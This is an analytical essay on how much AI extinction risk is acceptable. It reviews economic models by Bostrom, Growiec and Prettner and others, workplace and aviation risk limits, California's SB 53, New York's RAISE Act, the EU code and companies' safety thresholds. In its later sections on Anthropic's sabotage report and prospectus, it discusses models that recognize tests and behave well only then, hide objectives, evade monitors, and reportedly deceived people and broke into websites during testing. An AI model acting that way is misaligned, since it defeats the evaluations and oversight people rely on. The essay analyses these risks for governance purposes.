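*The Economics of p(doom)*, by Growiec and Prettner (2026), reaches a much stricter conclusion with a similar method. It compares growth of 1.75% a year under human control with growth of 30% a year in an economy run by AI. With logarithmic utility and a 3% discount rate, a chance of immediate extinction as high as 45% would be acceptable. If utility has a ceiling and people have what Growiec and Prettner consider a realistic aversion to risk, the highest acceptable chance is 0.28%.

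The 0.28% limit comes mostly from an assumption about how little a person can consume before life stops being worth living. The published numbers imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which puts it at little more than a dollar a year. A year of life is then worth about 430 times a year's consumption, or some $20 million, while US agencies value an entire life at roughly half that. With Jones's figure, which values a year of life at six times a year's consumption, the same formulas give a limit of about 16%.

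Their other main result is more robust. Even with logarithmic utility, it would be worth giving up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, the figure is still about 80%. So large a sacrifice can be worthwhile because an economy growing by 30% a year would make up for an 80% cut in a little over six years. If growth is slower, the sacrifice worth making is smaller.

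Growiec and Prettner also allow for AI that behaves well at first and causes extinction later. With the ceiling, their planner would accept certain extinction as long as it came at least 196 years after AI took over. Few people would endorse that choice, but the planner makes it because, at a 3% discount rate, everything after year 196 counts for only about 0.3% of the future's value.

### Waiting to find out

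Society may also be able to learn more before it decides. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showed in a 2024 article that delaying a transformative technology can be best if its harm is irreversible.

An invented example shows why. A technology would bring $1 trillion a year for ten years if it is safe, but there is a 10% chance that it does $50 trillion of permanent damage. Adopting it now is worth, in trillions,

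0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4

If a year of research would show whether the technology is safe, waiting is worth $8.1 trillion (0.9 × 9), about twice as much as adopting at once. But if people could reverse the damage after a year, so that they could lose at most $5 trillion, adopting at once would be worth $8.5 trillion (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5), more than waiting.

Extinction is irreversible, so this is a strong argument for delay wherever research can reduce the uncertainty. The argument is weaker if people can learn how a system behaves only by using it widely. The example also leaves out deaths during the delay that the technology could have prevented.

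### Bostrom's 97%

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that is fatal without treatment, because about 170,000 people die every day and nearly everyone now alive will die within decades. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that medicine developed by superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of 1/0.0007 ≈ 1,400 more years. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

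(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

*x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

This threshold is mainly a result of the 1,400 years. Bostrom's formulas give much lower ones under other assumptions:

| Assumption | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, all equally valuable | 97% |
| 1,400 years, with each extra year worth less than the one before | 93% |
| 1,400 years, with the future discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
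| 1,400 years, with both adjustments | 35% |
| 60 years instead of 40, all equally valuable | 33% |
| 60 years instead of 40, discounted at 3% a year | 15% |

Bostrom bases the diminishing value of extra years on health surveys, which suggest that doubling the length of a life makes it about 1.7 times as valuable. Those surveys asked about ordinary lifespans, so applying them to 1,400 years means extrapolating far beyond the data. Discounting matters more than diminishing value because most of the promised years are centuries away.

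Even 15% is higher than many estimates of the risk, and a calculation limited to people now alive supports taking substantial risks for large medical gains. But that calculation compares launching now with never launching, which few people propose.

### Fast at first, then a short pause

Bostrom's next model lets society choose the date. Waiting costs lives, but safety research lowers the risk in the meantime. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

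*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which the risk is falling. If it falls by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the formula gives 19%. Starting from a 50% risk, getting there takes 9.4 years.

| Yearly fall in the risk, starting from 50% | No discounting | 3% discount rate | 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch |
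|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | 29 years | Launch now |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |

If safety improves quickly, launching AI soon becomes safe enough, so the wait is short. If safety improves very slowly, launching at once can also be better, because people would die waiting for a small improvement. Discounting lengthens the wait by reducing the value of the distant years that a successful launch would add. But if life would also be much better after the launch, discounting gives a reason to launch sooner, because a delayed improvement counts for less.

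Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once a system capable of superintelligence exists but before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers could then test the real system and use it to help with the work. He expects progress to slow later, as the easy problems run out. Under his formula, when the risk is 10%, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it cuts that risk by about a fifth. A cut that large might be possible just after the system is built, but is less likely several years earlier or later. In many of his scenarios, it is therefore best to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years.

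The model overstates the harm of a short pause. It assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, or about 200 million people, but the actual figure is 62 million (170,000 a day), because most people have decades to live. With the true death rate, waiting a year at a 10% risk of catastrophe is worthwhile if it removes about 6% of that risk, rather than a fifth. Bostrom's argument for pausing late still holds, but the pause should probably be longer than he suggests.

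### Objections to the surgery comparison

Some people think a life of about 70 years is complete, so adding centuries to it has little value. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and grants that it would justify a much longer wait for superintelligence. He replies that extra years seem unattractive mostly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which the medicine he imagines would cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is a good argument that long lives are worth having, but it isn't evidence that superintelligence would provide them.

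Consent is a harder problem for the comparison, because patients decide on their own surgery, whereas a few people would launch superintelligence on behalf of everyone. Growiec and Prettner point out that those few may be company or political leaders who are unusually tolerant of the risk. People's interests also conflict. With a 3% discount rate, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with nine years left to live should accept a risk of up to 78%, but someone with 55 years left should accept only up to 36%.

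Bostrom recognizes the conflict and argues that giving priority to the worst off, who are often old, sick or poor, would favor an earlier launch. This doesn't amount to consent from the young, but a long delay would also harm people who never agreed to it, namely those who die before the treatments arrive. Neither choice has everyone's consent, which seems a reason for governments to decide this openly instead of leaving it to companies.

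The late burst of safety progress is also a guess. Bostrom partly answers this with a model in which the launch depends on test results instead of a fixed date. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk, so a system with a 10% risk passes three in a row 73% of the time, and one with a 20% risk does so 51% of the time. Such tests would catch a terrible system but could easily miss one with a risk of 10% or 20%. A system that behaved well only when it recognized a test would pass them all. Bostrom adds that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to delay when the results are bad.

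A pause can also go wrong in practice. One that comes too early may discredit later ones, and a ban with an exception for national security may move the work into the military. Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive if the leading developer uses its own lead for extra safety work, since the pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he says any such lead is now only a few months, which may be too short for the pause his model calls for. He offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a possible summary of his findings and does not recommend a particular policy.

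### Counting people who don't exist yet

Bostrom leaves future generations out of this paper and plans to treat them separately. Future generations also have little weight in most of the economists' results. One commenter in the forum discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth* objected that Jones's growth model leaves out the real arguments against extinction and so greatly overvalues options that risk it.

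In the spending model, Jones adds one future generation as large as the present one and assumes that each of its lives is worth twice the remaining life of an average adult today. That triples the value at stake and raises the best level of spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. If the cost of all ten years is counted, the best level rises from zero to about 2.7%.

In Jones's growth model, discounting the future less can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. When utility has a ceiling and AI brings infinite wealth immediately, the direction depends on whether AI also lengthens lives. If it doesn't, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, and the acceptable risk approaches zero as the discount rate does. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population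 grow faster forever and adds an enormous number of future people. In a simpler version with a fixed number of births each year, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population, and the acceptable risk is 50%.

Growiec and Prettner also find that cutting the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the acceptable risk from 45% to 88% with logarithmic utility but lowers it from 0.28% to 0.08% with their ceiling.

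The very high figures come from comparing AI now with no AI ever. If people could build it safely 50 years later, nearly all future generations would still get the longer lives and the wealth. They would lose almost nothing from the delay, while a reckless launch could keep them from ever existing. Anyone who gives future people much weight should therefore be far more willing to wait than Bostrom's model implies.

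If that model is changed so that only humanity's survival matters, deaths from old age during the wait no longer count against waiting, but other threats to humanity do. Suppose those threats carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The best time to launch is when the risk from AI has dropped to about 0.9%, which takes 38 years instead of 9.4. If the other threats carry a 1% chance each year, the best wait is about 17 years.

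## When laws and companies treat an AI risk as material

In economic models, the highest acceptable risk of extinction from AI ranges from below 1% to 97%, depending on the assumptions. The main AI laws don't adopt any such figure. Regulators of older industries sometimes state how large a risk may be, and the best-known limits come from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety.

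### Britain's tolerable risks

HSE treats an annual chance of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as unacceptable in all but exceptional cases. It regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, a risk is tolerable only if the employer has made it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces this scheme to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations.

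According to Risktec, a safety consultancy, HSE chose 1 in 1,000 because workers in high-risk occupations already faced about that much risk. So the limit is based on what people tolerated, not on a calculation of costs and benefits. It is also very loose for most jobs. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives the average British worker's annual risk of a fatal accident as less than 1 in 100,000.

British employers' main duty is to reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under a 1949 court decision about a miner killed underground, an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose 100 workers each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of death per year, and a safeguard costing $100,000 a year would halve it. That prevents 0.005 deaths a year, worth $71,000 at the American value of $14.2 million per death. An ordinary cost-benefit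 test would reject the safeguard. But the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) told an inquiry in the 1980s that costs up to three times the benefit could be reasonable for risks to workers. Here that means up to $213,000, so the employer has to pay for the safeguard.

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* also proposes treating an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year.

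Aviation regulators set a much stricter limit. Each system failure that could destroy an airliner must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. They explain that airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and that system failures caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible system failures that could destroy it, so they divided that rate by 100 to get the limit for each.

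The last step matters because a limit on total risk is easy to misuse. If a worker faces ten hazards, each with a 1-in-2,000 annual chance of death, every hazard passes HSE's test on its own, but the total is 1 in 200, five times the limit. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticize how industry uses such targets. HSE never meant one set of numbers to fit everything, and notes in its document on nuclear risk that people accept some hazards more readily than others.

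### "Foreseeable and material" in California

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the act in AGORA's database of AI laws, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

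The two harm thresholds are fairly consistent. Fifty-one deaths valued at $14.2 million each come to about $720 million, close to the $1 billion threshold for property damage. In the Delphi study of AI experts, by contrast, the thresholds for deaths and money differed by a factor of about 140.

The act doesn't define "material", and apparently no court or regulator has specified how probable a risk must be to count as material. In securities law, whether a risk is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude, so no single percentage would fit every risk. If California's courts adopted that test, an engineered pandemic would count as a material risk at a much lower probability than an incident that injures 51 people.

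The LEAP experts gave a 62% chance that an AI event will kill 50 people or cost $100 billion by 2050. Spread evenly, that is about 4% a year, or 200 times HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 for accidents of the same size. HSE's limit is for one site and the forecast covers all AI, but if twenty developers shared the risk equally, each one's share would still be ten times the limit. SB 53 covers only part of what the panel forecast, since it doesn't count cyberattacks that a person directs. Even so, it would be hard to argue that a risk of this size is immaterial.

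The act also doesn't specify a period over which to estimate the probability of harm. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) shows that the period matters because a harm that is very unlikely in any one interaction with an AI system can be likely to happen to somebody within a year. Risk also adds up across models. A 0.1% chance of harm per model per year becomes about 5% for ten models over five years.

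A low bar for "material" makes sense here because the act requires little of developers. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses its own thresholds, follow that framework, and summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The act does not set a level of risk at which a developer must withhold a model. Writing about a risk takes little effort, so even a small chance of disaster justifies requiring it, but a rule that blocked releases would need a clearer and probably higher threshold.

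### New York and the EU

New York's RAISE Act started out stricter in some ways. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) puts the original threshold for harm at 100 deaths or $1 billion. The legislature also wanted to ban the release of any model that created an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. Taken literally, "probable" means more likely than not, which would exclude nearly every catastrophe anyone has forecast.

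The final version of New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* drops the ban and copies California's definition almost word for word, including the undefined "material". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended act requires developers to describe their thresholds "in detail" and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations. These penalties give companies some reason to follow their frameworks, but also a reason to promise less in them.

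The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A voluntary code of practice helps developers of the most capable general-purpose models comply with the Act. Under Commitment 4 of the code, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, developers who sign agree to specify criteria for acceptable risk, check their models against them, and decide on that basis whether to go ahead. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that developers choose the acceptable level themselves but have to define measurable tiers of risk in advance, based on what a model can do, so they can't quietly loosen the standard when a release is due. None of this requires a developer to state a probability of harm.

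### What the companies' thresholds measure

All these rules lead back to the companies' own frameworks. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the thresholds for cyberattacks in three of them:

| Framework | Harm of concern | Threshold for cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands of people dead or badly injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | "High" if the model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets; "Critical" if it can break into many of the best-defended systems on its own |
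| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Severe" harm, without figures | Enough uplift in major attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Catastrophe; an early version mentioned thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | None; earlier versions had put off setting one |

None of the thresholds includes a probability. Google DeepMind's wording comes closest, since it refers to expected harm, but it gives no numbers, so nobody outside the company can tell when a model has reached the threshold. OpenAI's figures for severe harm are far above California's. An incident that killed 500 people would be ten times SB 53's threshold for catastrophe, but well short of OpenAI's "thousands".

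*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that other safety-critical industries express acceptable risk as severity times likelihood, while AI companies use capability in its place. They do this because a company can test before release whether a model finds software flaws, but the chance of a disaster also depends on how many criminals will try to use it and how good the defenses are. But the same capability can be much more dangerous in one setting than in another, so Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by a factor for how a company releases the model. The factor is 1 for a public service, lower if only vetted customers have access, and possibly higher if anyone can download the model and strip out its safeguards.

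In August 2026, OpenAI applied its threshold to Astra, a model it had not yet released, and announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" capabilities. This standard is cautious because it doesn't require proof that the model is dangerous, but it is also hard for a safe model to meet. If a model fails at an attack in all 50 attempts, the rule of three still allows a success rate of up to 6%. Somebody has to decide how much of that doubt to accept, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, criticizes the framework for not stating how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

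### "Very low but not negligible"

When companies do rate a risk, they usually use words rather than numbers. In February 2026, Anthropic published a "Sabotage Risk Report" on its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic assessed the risk that the model would, on its own initiative, tamper with research, software or decisions in a way that made a later catastrophe more likely, and called it "very low but not negligible".

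The argument has two main parts. Anthropic believed the model had no consistent dangerous goals, because staff had found none when they put it in staged situations, examined its internal workings and watched how people used it. Anthropic also believed the model wasn't good enough at deception to have fooled them, because it usually failed when tested on completing a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Monitoring inside the company was a further safeguard.

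This is real evidence, but its strength depends on how a dangerous model would behave in the tests. Suppose there is a 5% chance beforehand that a model has dangerous goals, and that a harmless model passes the tests 95% of the time. If a dangerous one would pass only 10% of the time, a pass cuts the 5% to about 0.6%. If it can recognize a test and behave well, and so passes 90% of the time, a pass cuts the 5% only to 4.7%. (The numbers are invented.)

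Anthropic has since given reasons to worry about the second case. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) quotes the company's statement to investors that models' possible awareness of testing is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that, by late September, AI models had deceived people, created fake identities and broken into government websites during testing. These incidents make it harder to give newer models the same rating as in February on the same kind of evidence. They don't show that the February rating was wrong, because they involved several models and nothing like a catastrophe followed.

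Readers also can't tell what "very low" means, because Anthropic didn't attach a probability to it. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When one of them, Sherman Kent, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, the answers ran from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed on the wording. With a catastrophe, the range could be much wider. Most people would call both 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million very low. For an event that kills a tenth of humanity, the first means about 83,000 expected deaths and the second about 83.

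### Rivals and benefits

Companies often judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that they don't all use the same baseline. If the baseline includes rivals' models, a release can look harmless because others have already released similar models. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Under its own conditions, OpenAI can relax its safeguards only if it announces the change, judges that overall risk won't rise much, and stays more protective than the rival.

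The reasoning is sound for one company but can badly understate the risk when several companies use it. Suppose the annual chance of a major attack is 0.1%, and one highly capable model would raise it to 1%. If two companies are about to release such models, each can truthfully argue that its own release changes almost nothing, because the other's will raise the risk to 1% anyway. Both then release their models, and neither counts the 0.9 percentage points they added together.

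Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic, which calls safety "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind, which says its framework will protect society effectively only if other developers offer similar protection. Both companies are right, and this is a reason to adopt common rules rather than to weaken private ones.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) begins by mentioning the significant benefits of capable AI, but its thresholds count only harm. A model that finds software flaws might add $5 billion a year to the damage from cyberattacks while helping defenders prevent $8 billion, so it could cross a threshold and still be worth having. Leaving out benefits would be a serious fault if crossing a threshold meant a permanent ban, but it usually means adding safeguards. Giving defenders access first, for example, could keep much of the $8 billion benefit and avoid much of the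 $5 billion in damage.

### Should there be a number?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI 0% on whether it states the risk it will tolerate as a probability and a severity. Such a statement would let outsiders compare companies and see whether a company accepts more risk than a chemical plant is allowed to. Companies would also have to add up risks across models, as aviation regulators did across failures.

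AI companies can't yet calculate risk well enough to show that they meet a limit. The top of Righetti's range for deaths from AI-assisted bioterrorism is more than 200 times the bottom. A company that had to prove its risk was below 1 in 1,000 could probably do so by choosing convenient inputs, and the result would look more scientific than "very low" but be no better. Fouchier's calculation of one infection in 33 billion years was partly an example of this.

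A compromise is to use the number earlier, when choosing the capability threshold. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommended this in 2024, and Anterola and colleagues follow them. Righetti's model can illustrate the method. In it, each percentage point that AI adds to science graduates' success rate at making a virus raises the annual chance of an epidemic by about 0.03 points. If a government would tolerate at most 0.1 points of added risk, the capability threshold is an uplift of about 3 points:

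0.1 / 0.031 ≈ 3.2

The test therefore has to detect a rise in the success rate from 5% to 8%. Doing that reliably takes a trial with about 2,100 people, by the usual statistical standards, and Active Site's trial had 153. A company that relied on a trial of that size would probably miss an uplift it had agreed was unacceptable, and nobody would notice without doing this calculation.

Anterola and colleagues found that estimating expected harm works better for some AI risks than for others. For cyberattacks, they started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, within a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that raised this by 1% would add $5 billion a year, five times California's figure for property damage. Yet the harm might consist of thousands of small thefts, none of which would be a catastrophe under a law that applies to single incidents. For biological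 weapons, they judged the evidence too weak to support any number. For AI that automates AI research, they proposed watching for a jump in the rate of progress instead of estimating expected harm.

Using numbers to set thresholds seems the best of these options for now. If the model behind the number is wrong, the threshold will be wrong too, but people can find the mistake and argue about it before a company has a finished product and a release date.

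### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public, on October 26, 2026. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of its 335 pages cover risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning includes no probability, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

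The length of the risk list in Anthropic's IPO filing is weak evidence of how worried the company is. Shareholders can sue over a risk that a company left out, but rarely over one it included, so lawyers include nearly everything. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played down the danger by mentioning extinction only briefly and treating most problems with controlling its models as ordinary ones.

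Securities law also measures severity by what shareholders could lose. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that kills a million people and bankrupts a company worth $1.3 trillion, which is roughly what investors expected Anthropic to be worth. The expected loss to shareholders is $1.3 billion. The expected loss of life is 1,000 deaths, or $14.2 billion at $14.2 million per death. Extinction would wipe out every other investment as well, so even a large chance of it gives an investor little reason to prefer another company's shares.

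Elsewhere in the prospectus, Anthropic said that its ability to measure whether its models behave as intended may decline, because they are getting better at hiding their objectives. It also said that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. An insurer's premium is normally an estimate of risk from someone who loses money if the estimate is wrong, and there may never be such an estimate for the worst AI accidents. *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, in Hürriyet Daily News, quotes Anthropic's admission that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less careful competitors.

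Wang and Soni report that the draft prospectus did not give Anthropic's spending on safety research. Earlier in September, the company had disclosed that safety work took up roughly 6% of its AI research computing during one week in July.
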